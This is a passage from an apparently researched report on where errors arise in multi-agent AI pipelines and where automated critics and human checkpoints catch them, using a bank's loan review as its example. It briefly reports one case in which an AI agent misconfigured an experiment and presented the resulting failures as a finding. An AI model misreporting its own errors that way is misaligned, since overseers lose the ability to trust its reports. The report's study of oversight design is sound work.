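Most pairs of checks fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact share of errors that both checks miss:

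p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With two miss rates of 20%, the formula becomes 4% + 16% × ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5, 12% of errors get past both checks. The correlation can also be negative, and at −0.25 no errors get past both. A program that matches figures and an agent that looks only for missing topics might come close to that, because each looks for errors that the other isn't designed to find.

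### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company tended to agree more, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

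These figures show how similar the models' wrong answers are, but the formula depends on how often both models are wrong. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate the figures, since good models would give the same right answer and all be marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this problem in a test where 15 small models estimated quantities. Two models' errors on the same question had a correlation of roughly 0.65. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the average error by only about 5%, so a faulty key wasn't the main cause.

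That study also found that answers from copies of one model vary almost independently around that model's average answer. Asking the bank's summarizer the same question ten times would therefore reduce random slips but not a misreading it makes every time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, which is close to checking a summary against a filing. A standard formula converts the average correlation between their errors, φ, into a number of independent votes:

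k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

With k = 9 judges and a correlation of φ = 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible, because Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and included many sentences that people disagreed about.

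Measuring correlations only between pairs of models can also make a larger panel look safer than it is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. The correlations between pairs predicted that all the models would fail on 2.3% of the problems, but they all failed on 17 (5.2%), and no vote could have chosen the right answer on those.

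A majority vote may be wrong even when one of the models is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Choosing models from different companies seems to help less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues paired 15 open-weight models and read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one method of reading them, pairs from different families made less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but both models in a pair still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another method, pairs from different families did slightly worse.

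In the example with 20% miss rates, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce joint misses from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both miss rates to 15% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce joint misses to 6.8%. The bank may therefore gain more from an accurate reviewer than from one made by a different company.

Redundancy can still be worthwhile. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which a majority vote among three agent-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. But in another experiment it describes, combining models brought less than half the gain it would have if their errors had been independent.

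### Models that judge their own work

A reviewer that uses the same model as the summarizer may also favor the summary because it resembles what the reviewer would have written. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, found that every model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding who wrote each answer removed only about 8% of this bias, so most of it seems to come from something in the answers themselves.

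By contrast, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after accounting for the quality of the work and differences between judges. Kimi K2.6 had the largest apparent preference for its own choices, but nearly every other judge also rated those choices highly.

A judge that can't solve a difficult question may also approve a wrong answer, no matter which model wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a similarly capable model's wrong answer. The bank could run this test on its own summaries, or have a different, equally accurate model review them if it has one.

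### What a reviewer can learn from a draft

A reviewer that sees only the summary can check whether it is consistent, but not whether it is true. It can catch a percentage that doesn't match the two figures beside it, or a claim that conflicts with common knowledge. But like the analyst, it has no other source of facts about the furniture maker, so it can't detect that the summary left out a fall in revenue, or that a figure is wrong if it fits the rest of the page.

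Gorbett and colleagues measured how many errors a pure consistency test can find. They gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as one that 61 is less than 72 and one that it is greater. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, which a checker can see without knowing the right answer. The test misses the error when a model accepts only the false claim, because the model hasn't contradicted itself. Contradictions revealed between 5% and 78% of the errors that two models shared, depending on the data and on how the researchers read the models' verdicts.

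A research report can also be coherent and wrong. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer with only the write-up might approve the report, because they would need the settings and logs to trace the failures to the limit.

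The inspector in Bu and colleagues' mathematics pipeline likewise helped far more when it could see the original problem.

### A critic with a fresh context

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 ways of checking the work of programming agents. (A harness is the software that gives a model tools and manages its work.) The study tested seven models on about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks: Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs in real software. The table shows the average change in the share of tasks solved, in percentage points.

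| Type of check | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench | Cost relative to no added check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–1.08× |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–1.12× |
| Agent rechecks its own work at the end | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | Up to 1.76× |
| Separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.25× |

The critic was a cheaper model that started with an empty context window. It received the task and the agent's changes and could run its own tests, but it couldn't edit the work. It sent its findings to the agent, which made corrections. In one case, an agent had written a search pattern for log files that passed the agent's own tests. The critic tried a line with the date before the IP address and found that the pattern missed it.

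Some critics also saw the author agent's trajectory, the record of what it had done. That record might reveal a bad assumption or lead the critic to adopt it. On Terminal-Bench, the two designs with the trajectory gained 8.4 and 9.5 points, and the two without it gained 5.9 and 6.9. On SWE-bench, the gains were 6.1 and 3.9 with the trajectory, and 5.1 and 6.6 without it. On a third test, of visual and interactive products, human raters favored the designs without it.

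The Terminal-Bench advantage is also smaller than it looks, because the researchers compared one of the designs that omitted the trajectory with a higher baseline. The final success rates were 63.5% and 64.6% with the trajectory and 62.7% and 62.0% without it. With so few tasks, that difference could easily be chance. Reading the trajectory raised the critic's cost by 29% to 43%, so Zhang, Zhu and colleagues recommend leaving it out by default.

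The experiment doesn't show why the critic helped, because adding it introduced a different model, a fresh context and extra testing all at once. The critic doesn't seem to need to come from a different model family. Qwen3.7-Max had a critic from its own family and gained more on Terminal-Bench than any other model, though it gained little on SWE-bench.

Adding critics brought smaller returns. Success on Terminal-Bench rose from 62.7% with one critic to 64.4% with two and 65.8% with four.

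The results may not carry over fully to the bank, because a critic can get new evidence about whether a program works by running it, which it can't do with a loan summary. The closest equivalent is to give the critic the filing and ask it to list the facts that matter for repayment before it reads the summary.

### Ways back to the evidence

The bank can also give later agents access to the evidence, so that they don't depend entirely on the summary.

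#### Links from claims to passages

The summarizer could link each claim to the exact passage behind it. If it must also quote the supporting words, an ordinary program can check that they appear in the filing. This would catch an invented quotation, but not a figure copied from last year's column or an omitted fact, which would have no link to check.

Links are more useful if they also record which conclusions depend on which facts. *VALG* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematics system called Danus that stores each claim with its proof and the earlier claims it relies on. If Danus later rejects a claim, it can remove everything that depends on that claim. If an audit corrected the furniture maker's revenue, similar records would let the bank find every estimate and recommendation that used the old figure.

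#### Shared files

Anthropic's 2025 account of its multi-agent research system compares repeated retelling to a "game of telephone". The remedy is for subagents to save their full work in external storage and give the orchestrator a short reference to it, which also avoids copying long outputs through the conversation.

A file helps only if somebody opens it, so the bank could require the analyst to do so whenever a figure affects the repayment estimate. The bank should also store the filings themselves, because a subagent's notes may already contain the error.

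#### A second retrieval

A second retriever could search for documents without seeing what the first one found. If it saw those results, it might use the same search terms or conclude that the search was finished. The two should also use different sources where possible, such as the bank's archive and a public company register. If both search the same collection and the filing isn't in it, both will miss it.

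The overlap between the two searches gives a rough estimate of how many relevant documents both missed. Suppose one finds 20 relevant documents, the other finds 16, and 12 appear in both. The second search found 12 of the first one's 20 documents, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all relevant documents, there are about 27 in total (16/0.6). The two searches found 24 different documents, so about three are missing. This is usually an underestimate, because documents that are hard for one search to find tend to be hard for the other too.

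A second source was also the most effective remedy in Kwon's access-control tests, though the staff directory there was always right.

#### Several readings in place of one

Sometimes the evidence is available but ambiguous. *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors* (Finkel, Manning and Ng, 2006) addresses this problem in pipelines of language-processing programs. One program might mark the names in a sentence, another work out its grammar, and a third use both to decide who did what to whom. Normally, each program passes on only its most probable output, so a wrong choice between close alternatives at the start affects every later step.

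They instead drew a random output from each program, with more probable outputs coming up more often, and passed it to the next program. They repeated this many times and chose the most common final answer. In effect, this estimates

P(answer) = Σ P(reading) × P(answer | reading)

where the sum covers all possible combinations of earlier outputs. The method improved results both for identifying who did what to whom and for judging whether one text follows from another.

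Suppose a digit in the furniture maker's profit is smudged. The summarizer gives a 40% probability to $680,000, 35% to $630,000 and 25% to $620,000. Last year's profit was $650,000. An ordinary pipeline passes on $680,000, and the analyst concludes that profit rose. But profit fell under both of the lower readings, so the probability of a fall is 60%.

With five samples, the majority would show a fall about 68% of the time, and with 21 samples, about 83%. The bank should still show the loan officer how the samples split, since an officer who sees 12 falls and 9 rises would probably ask for a clearer copy.

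Finkel, Manning and Ng used programs that assign explicit probabilities. The bank would have to run a language model several times and count its answers, which shows how often the model produces a reading but not how likely that reading is to be right. If the model misreads the digit the same way every time, every run will give the same wrong profit.

#### What each design costs

Suppose the bank's documents contain 50,000 tokens and each handoff contains 1,500. After retrieval, the summarizer reads the documents, and the analyst and writer each read one handoff. The total is 53,000 tokens. The table gives rough totals for the alternatives, counting only what the agents read.

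| Design | Tokens read | Extra time | Extra complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links (the analyst opens five passages of 400 tokens) | 55,000 | A few lookups | Links must still work when documents change |
| Shared file (the analyst and writer each read 10,000 tokens of notes) | 73,000 | Longer reading | Storage, access rights and versions |
| Second retrieval and summary, then a comparison | 106,000 | One more step if the searches run in parallel | A rule for disagreements |
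| Five readings carried forward | 65,000 to 265,000 | Little if they run in parallel | Combining five results |
| Critic with the documents | 104,500, plus revisions | A review and any revisions | Deciding when to stop revising |
| One agent with everything | 50,000 or more | No handoffs | Little, but fewer places to check |

Five readings use 65,000 tokens if all five summaries can share one pass through the documents, and 265,000 if the whole pipeline runs five times. Links restore access with by far the fewest tokens, but an agent following them can find an omission only if it reads beyond the linked passage. A critic with the documents uses about twice as many tokens as the basic pipeline and could find the missing fall in revenue.

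### The case for one agent

All these designs repair damage that a single agent with the full documents might avoid. That agent would still have "may have fallen about 8%, unaudited" in its context window when it estimated repayment and wrote the recommendation. In Liu's games, the difference between a chain of agents and a single agent disappeared when each agent in the chain received the complete record. A single agent is also easier to build and test.

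The argument is weaker when an applicant has more documents than one context window can handle well. Anthropic reports that its multi-agent system did 90.2% better than a single agent on its internal research test. But its multi-agent systems used nearly four times as many tokens as single agents, so some of the gain may have come from doing more work. When Kim, Gu and colleagues held computing budgets equal, whether multiple agents did better than one depended on the task.

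An agent may also fail to use evidence that is in its context window. A single agent can misread the filing and build on its own mistake, and there is no handoff where a gate like those in the financial pipeline could stop the error. The bank could partly fix this by having the agent write down the key figures, each with the passage it came from, before it calculates anything.

For an application with 50,000 tokens of documents, a single agent followed by a critic that can also read them seems the better starting point. It would cost roughly as much as adding the critic to the four-agent pipeline, and there would be fewer steps at which the fall in revenue could be omitted. The bank could run both versions on the same past applications and count how many important facts each one loses. If the single agent starts to miss facts as the files get longer, the bank would have a good reason to divide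 the reading among several agents.

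## Where human checkpoints should sit

Whichever design the bank chooses, its loan officer has time to check only part of what the agents produce. Deciding how to spend that time is an allocation problem that depends on five quantities:

- how often each agent makes an error that changes the decision
- how likely the officer is to catch that error at each point in the pipeline
- how much a check costs
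- how much work the agents and the officer have to redo after a correction
- how much harm the error does if it escapes

The best place for a human check depends only partly on how often each agent makes errors, because frequent errors may be easy to catch later or do little harm. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in testing agent-written software, where the aim is to reach a required level of confidence with as little human judgment, agent capability and computing as possible. They expect human judgment to be one of the two main bottlenecks.

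### Inspection on production lines

Manufacturers have a similar problem when a product passes through several stages and could be inspected after any of them. Lindsay and Bishop (1964), in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, showed that under the cheapest plan, the factory inspects either every item or none after any given stage.

This is because costs in their model rise in proportion to the number of items. If inspecting an item costs 10 cents and saves 15 cents on average, each inspection gains 5 cents, so the factory should inspect every item. If it saves only 8 cents, the factory should inspect none. By the same logic, if all loan applications looked equally risky, the officer should check either every summary or only a small sample to measure the error rate.

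*A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies* (Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding, 2006) lists the assumptions behind this result: items move along a single line, every stage produces defects at a constant rate, inspectors never make mistakes, and the factory scraps the defective items they find. Of the 58 inspection papers the survey classifies, 32 assume that inspectors never make mistakes.

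Many of the papers also assume that customers can always tell whether a product is good, but the bank can't count on this. The furniture maker may repay a loan based on a bad summary, and if it defaults, the bank may never trace the loss to the fall in revenue that the summary left out.

The basic trade-off in these models is between inspection costs and waste. Inspecting only finished products keeps inspection costs low, but scrapping one wastes everything that went into it. Inspecting earlier costs more but wastes less, and according to Mandroli and colleagues, it often makes the cause of a defect easier to find.

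Trippi (1968) quantified this trade-off in *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning* for a line of 48 identical stages. Each stage had a 2% chance of ruining an item and a 5% chance of causing a repairable defect. Every defective item that left the factory cost $20. The table shows the total cost of quality for a batch of 1,000 items.

| Inspections | Position | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $19,386 |
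| 1 | After the last stage | $4,548 |
| 2 | Near the middle and at the end | $3,775 |
| 3 | Roughly even spacing, with one at the end | $3,620 |
| 4 (cheapest) | Roughly even spacing, with one at the end | $3,580 |
| 10 | Roughly even spacing, with one at the end | $3,740 |

The final inspection saved almost $15,000, the next one $773 and the third $155. Exact positions hardly mattered, since four ways of spacing six inspections differed in cost by less than 0.1%.

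The final inspection works so well because Trippi's inspectors never miss a defect, however early in the line it arose. The only benefit of inspecting earlier is to avoid wasting further work on ruined items. When processing became more expensive toward the end of the line, the best number of inspections rose from four to 18.

The bank's situation differs on both points. Rerunning an agent may cost only a few cents, so wasted work is a weak reason for an early check. But the officer may well miss an early error, because a wrong figure can become a vague phrase by the time it reaches the recommendation. Trippi mentions a physical equivalent, a part that is easy to test until its outer casing goes on and impossible to test afterward.

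Later models allow for inspectors who make mistakes. *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* reports that the best policy at a stage is usually to inspect in one range of conditions and not in another, but that this pattern doesn't always hold. The bank should therefore calculate the result for each position rather than rely on a rule of thumb.

### Checks that save the user time

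Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, applied the same kind of planning to AI agents. They first watched eight people supervise agents that booked travel, filled shopping carts, processed invoices, edited images and played a cooking game. In one booking, the agent's log said it had clicked July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9. People usually dealt with errors like this in four steps:

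1. **Confirm.** They look at the finished booking and notice that the dates are wrong.
2. **Diagnose.** They go through the agent's steps from the beginning until they find the wrong click.
3. **Correct.** They tell the agent what to change.
4. **Redo.** They wait while the agent repeats that step and everything after it.

Participants confirmed the result in all 40 trials, went on to diagnosis in 35 and made a correction in 33. Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end.

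The researchers then wrote a program that places checks so as to minimize the expected time. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. If every step takes equally long to check and redo, the expected remaining time is

T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [(m − i)D + (j − m + 1)R + V(m − 1)]

where the sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. C is the time to confirm a result, D the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, and R the time to redo one step. V(j) is the expected time from step j onward if the user places all later checks as well as possible.

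If the user finds no error, the work continues from step j. If the first error is at step m, the user inspects m − i steps, the agent redoes j − m + 1 steps, and step m − 1 becomes the last step known to be correct. The formula omits the time needed to explain a correction because the user has to correct every error no matter where the checks are.

The program starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backward. For each step, it compares all possible positions for the next check and keeps the fastest. Lindsay and Bishop also used this method, called dynamic programming. *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* solves a similar problem by finding the cheapest route from one inspection to the next.

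A two-step task shows how the answer can change. Suppose confirming takes 2 minutes, inspecting a step takes 1 minute, and redoing a step takes 10 minutes. The table gives the expected time, not counting the agent's first attempt.

| Accuracy of each step | Check after each step | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.9 minutes | 6.1 minutes |
| 80% | 10.5 minutes | 11.2 minutes |

Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of a 16-step task. The program placed a check after nearly every step when accuracy was 70% or lower, and only one check, at the end, when it was 99%. When some steps were less reliable than others, the program concentrated its checks there.

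#### The 48-person study

The main study compared the program's schedule of intermediate checks with a single check at the end. Each of 48 participants supervised scripted agents on shopping, image editing and cooking tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Intermediate checks cut the average time per task by 13.54%, from 264.70 seconds to 228.86. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, and seven preferred the end check.

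Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% for early errors and 2% for errors in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% for late ones.

The 13.54% saving appears to come only from trials that contained an error, since the analysis covers three pairs of trials per person and the error-free trial was in addition to those. At the accuracy rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have no errors, and extra checks would only slow those down. Other runs would have several errors, which probably favors intermediate checks. The saving in ordinary use could therefore be larger or smaller.

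The exact schedule may also matter less than the number of checks. In a separate simulation, the program's schedule was only slightly faster than checks placed randomly at the best frequency. Trippi found a similar result for identical production stages.

For the bank, the model's main limitation is that it minimizes time, not harm. It assumes that the user recognizes every error at a check, so all errors are gone by the end and the position of the checks only affects how long this takes. In the first study, however, participants missed an error in five of the 40 trials.

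Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some failures cost money or can't be reversed, such as deleting a file permanently. They suggest studying checks that would be mandatory before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

The model also counts the time users spend waiting for the agent, whose work took up 78% of the total time in the study. A loan officer could do something else while waiting, so avoiding reruns would save the bank less time than the model estimates.

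### Choosing which cases a person sees

The all-or-nothing rule from manufacturing applies when items look alike. If the bank can tell which applications are riskier, it can send only those to the officer. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this, Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY). READY looks for the cheapest oversight policy that reaches a chosen level of reliability, then tests that policy on new cases.

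They tried it on 750 audits of patient records with 16 AI systems. One audit question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated how confident it was. The policy accepted verdicts above a confidence threshold and sent the others to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

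where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that the clinician gets right.

For each system, the researchers used half of the cases to find the threshold that needed the least review. They required an estimated reliability five percentage points above the target, to allow for luck in those cases. They then applied that threshold, unchanged, to the other half. A policy qualified only if the lower limit of a 95% confidence bound was at or above the target. The table shows some results for a target of 76%.

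| System | Right without review | Sent to a clinician | Estimated reliability | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | Only with full review |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its stated confidence predicted its mistakes less well. GLM-5.2 narrowly reached the target on the new cases, but its lower limit was only 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used just five different confidence values, and none of them was usable as a threshold.

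No clinicians took part in this test. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians would get 90% of the reviewed cases right, so no target above 90% was reachable. Even a target of 85% would have required sending more than 90% of cases to clinicians, whichever system did the audits. Sonnet 5's policy would still qualify if clinicians were right 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4's would need them to be right about 81% of the time.

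READY can also include a limit on harm, such as a maximum probability of a severe error, but the clinical test didn't use one. All the reviews came after the system had finished, so the results show which cases to send to a person but not where in a pipeline to check them. Testing earlier checks would require new runs, because a correction changes what later agents receive.

The bank would also have to choose which agent's confidence score to use. A score from an agent that can read the filing would be more useful than one from the writer, because the doubt in the filing may never have reached the writer.

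### One checkpoint for the loan applications

Suppose the officer can carefully check one agent's output per application against the original documents. The best place for that check depends on which agent makes the most errors, as an invented example shows.

The officer catches 80% of errors in the output where they first appear, 50% one handoff later, 30% two handoffs later and 20% three handoffs later. Of every 1,000 applications, 120 contain one serious error each, and later agents don't correct any of them. The table shows how many of these errors escape. Its column headings give the number of errors made by the retriever, summarizer, analyst and writer, in that order.

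| Position of the check | Weak summarizer (20, 70, 20, 10) | Weak analyst (20, 20, 70, 10) | Weak writer (20, 20, 10, 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the retriever | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| After the summarizer | **54** | 94 | 94 |
| After the analyst | 63 | **48** | 96 |
| After the writer | 77 | 67 | **49** |

With a weak summarizer, a check of the summary catches 56 of the summarizer's 70 errors and 10 of the retriever's 20. It misses the other 54 errors in the pipeline, including all 30 by the analyst and the writer. Even a perfect check at this point would miss those 30, because they occur after the officer reviews the summary.

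These results depend on how quickly errors become harder to catch. If the officer caught 80% of all errors at the end, however old they were, only 24 would escape and the end check would be best in all three cases. This is close to the manufacturing result. In the example with a weak summarizer, the end check is the better choice if it catches more than 55% of all errors.

#### Adding harm and cost

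A count of errors gives them all equal weight. Suppose the writer's errors are wrong loan amounts that cost the bank $50,000 each, while the other agents' errors cost $5,000 each. With the weak summarizer, checking the summary would then leave $720,000 of harm per 1,000 applications, and checking the recommendation would leave $475,000. Checking the recommendation is now better, even though it leaves 77 errors instead of 54.

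If each check takes $30 of the officer's time, checking 1,000 summaries costs $30,000 and catches 66 errors, or about $455 per error. Checking is clearly worthwhile if the average error costs $5,000, but not if most errors are harmless misspellings.

#### Leaving room for automated gates

An automated gate can also change where a person should check. Suppose a program catches and corrects 60% of the weak summarizer's errors, leaving 28 of the 70. A human check of the summary would then let 46 errors through, a check of the analysis 42, and a check of the recommendation 48. The officer should now check the analysis, assuming the errors the program missed are no harder for a person to catch than the ones it caught.

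#### Estimating the error rates

To decide where to put checks, the bank needs reasonable estimates of error rates, and intuition may not provide them. In the 48-person study, many participants thought shopping was too simple to need frequent checks, and were frustrated when the agent still made mistakes.

Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from benchmark results and updating them with each new outcome. For example, the bank could treat a benchmark accuracy of 90% as if it had seen 18 good summaries and two bad ones. If the officer then found nine bad summaries in 30, the estimate would fall to 78% (39 good out of 50). The bank would have to judge how much weight to give the benchmark. It would also need to sample the work of agents it doesn't normally check, or its accuracy estimates for them would never change.

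### Comparing the candidate positions

#### After the retriever chooses sources

A wrong choice of documents affects every later agent, and when checking them the officer could see within a minute that the accounts belong to another company or are three years old.

Missing documents are harder to notice. An officer looking at 12 plausible titles can't tell that a thirteenth is missing without a list of what every application should contain. Ordinary software could compare the two lists, leaving mainly the unusual cases to a person. In all three versions of the example, a check at this position lets the most errors through, because most errors arise after it. It makes most sense when the retriever is unreliable or the later work is expensive.

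#### Before facts become calculations or narrative

At this point, the officer can still compare "$4.6 million" directly with the filing. Singh and Pawar's financial experiment supports checking here, at least for wrong figures that enter early. The officer could also find omissions by reading the filing before the summary.

That takes time, though, and may repeat much of the summarizer's work. A program can match most figures with less effort, so the officer's time is probably better spent looking for what the summary leaves out. The bank would still need a later check for the analyst's and writer's mistakes, perhaps just before the writer turns the repayment estimate into prose.

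#### Where agents disagree or doubt is high

This takes the least of the officer's time, because most applications never reach the officer. If two retrievers find different filings, or two analysts reach opposite conclusions from the same filing, the officer also knows what to look at.

But the signal has to be related to the errors. In the clinical test, a randomly chosen right verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 56% to 71% of the time, depending on the system, where guessing would give 50%. More accurate systems weren't noticeably better at this. Some of the Gemini models stated 100% confidence in up to 73% of cases.

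Agreement can be just as misleading, since two analysts that read the same incomplete summary will probably make the same errors. So the bank should also send the officer a random sample of the applications on which its agents agree and are confident.

#### Before an irreversible action

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that human attention belongs before consequential actions that are hard to reverse, and also where uncertainty is high or an action affects other people. A checkpoint after a payment or message has been sent "records consent too late", however careful the reviewer is.

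These actions can come before the final step. Suppose the bank's analyst can send email, and asks the hotel chain to confirm its contract with the furniture maker. The message reveals that the furniture maker has applied for a loan, and nobody can take that back. A check of the final recommendation would come too late, so a person should approve the email before it goes out.

It is hard to tell how common such checkpoints are. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Forty clearly described the tools the agents use, but only six clearly described where checkpoints are placed. Some developers may have checkpoints they don't describe in these documents.

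The main drawback of placing the checkpoint here is that early errors may be hard to see by then. Shi and DiFranzo also warn that constant requests for approval lead to habit and fatigue, so the bank should reserve them for actions that matter.

A late check can still use evidence from earlier stages. Before signing the loan, the officer could see the main figures next to the passages they came from, the analyst's calculations, and a list of anything that got worse since last year. The officer would then have a chance to catch every agent's errors, with some of the advantages of an early check. Since the agents can easily redo their work, the bank would lose little by finding a summarizer's error at this point, as long as no agent had already acted on it.

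The experiments described here didn't test this arrangement with loan officers, and reading more material takes longer. In the example with a weak summarizer, the arrangement would let fewer errors through than a check of the summary only if it raised the share of errors caught at the end from 36% to more than 55%.

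## What human reviewers catch and miss

The loan officer in the previous example caught 80% of fresh errors, but a real officer might catch far fewer. One reason is automation bias, which leads people to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) credits Mosier and colleagues with dividing the resulting mistakes into two types. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person gives up a correct judgment to follow wrong advice.

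Both could happen at the bank. The officer might not look for a fall in revenue because the recommendation doesn't mention one. Or the officer might at first think the furniture maker is too weak for a $2 million loan, then approve the loan after reading a confident recommendation.

### How strong automation bias is

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computer-aided pathology, describes a common way to measure the bias. Researchers record a person's judgment, show them the machine's output, and count how often they abandon a correct judgment after seeing wrong output. This excludes mistakes the person would have made anyway.

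*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar design to compare the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Participants identified something, saw an AI system's advice, and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched to follow wrong advice at a rate of 9.0% (143 cases), compared with 3.9% for the cadets (20 cases). The cadets were not similarly better at accepting correct advice. The experiment measured only commission errors, and omissions may matter more at the bank.

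The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work or when they had a favorable view of AI. If the bank's officer can approve a loan with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it, some bad loans will probably get through for that reason alone.

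Many experiments may overstate automation bias among professionals, though. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and a reason to finish quickly. Three others tested experts on tasks like those in their jobs and found much weaker evidence. The four studies that found no evidence of it also tested experts on suitable tasks.

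A loan officer is more like those experts than like an online worker. But the officer may have dozens of applications waiting, and researchers disagree about whether time pressure makes the bias worse. The bias may also apply to advice from people. In one experiment described in the medical imaging paper, clinicians were equally accurate whether the same wrong advice supposedly came from an AI or a human expert. Telling the officer whether a person or an AI wrote the recommendation may therefore make little difference.

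### Reviewing an agent's finished task

Most of these experiments involve a single suggestion, but an agent's work may contain dozens of steps. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people judge a whole completed task. Twenty regular users of AI agents each reviewed two or three tasks, for 46 sessions in total. They watched a replay of the agent's work, then decided whether the agent had succeeded.

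In 23 sessions, participants had a chat window with the original request, a checklist of the agent's progress and the results. In the other 23, they could also open a workflow, a diagram showing the inputs and outputs of each of the agent's steps. Participants judged the task correctly in 15 of the workflow sessions (65%) and 7 of the chat-only sessions (30%).

| Task | Error | Right with chat | Right with workflow |
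|---|---|---|---|
| Screening job applicants | The agent treated a fictional place as part of Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sorting news articles | The request mixed up where relevant and irrelevant articles should go | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Cataloging books | The request left out a separate list for non-fiction | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Recording customer reviews | The agent added all the reviews, not just new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

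The workflow helped most when the error changed the shape of the diagram, as when the missing book list appeared as a missing branch. The workflow helped least with the job applicants, because the mistake was in the content of a CV. At the bank, a diagram could show that the analyst never opened the filing, but the officer would have to open the summarizer's step and compare the texts to see that "may have fallen" had become "fell".

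Accuracy also varied widely with how people checked. Those who looked only at the agent's output were right in 1 of 10 sessions. One participant saw three CVs in the folder and three entries in the spreadsheet, and assumed the agent had succeeded. People who compared sources, such as the request and the output, were right in 17 of 23 sessions. But participants chose how to check, so the more careful ones might have done better with either method.

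The study was small. It estimated that the workflow multiplied the odds of a correct judgment by about 14, but the standard error is so large that anything from 2 to 100 is plausible. Wu and colleagues also refined the software on the same tasks they used in the study, so its diagrams may be less accurate on new tasks.

A more serious limitation is that every session contained an error, so a participant who rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The study therefore can't show whether the workflow made people better at telling good work from bad or just more suspicious. The 30% is still worrying, because participants accepted failed work in most of the chat sessions even though the researchers had asked them to judge it.

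### What makes a checkpoint effective

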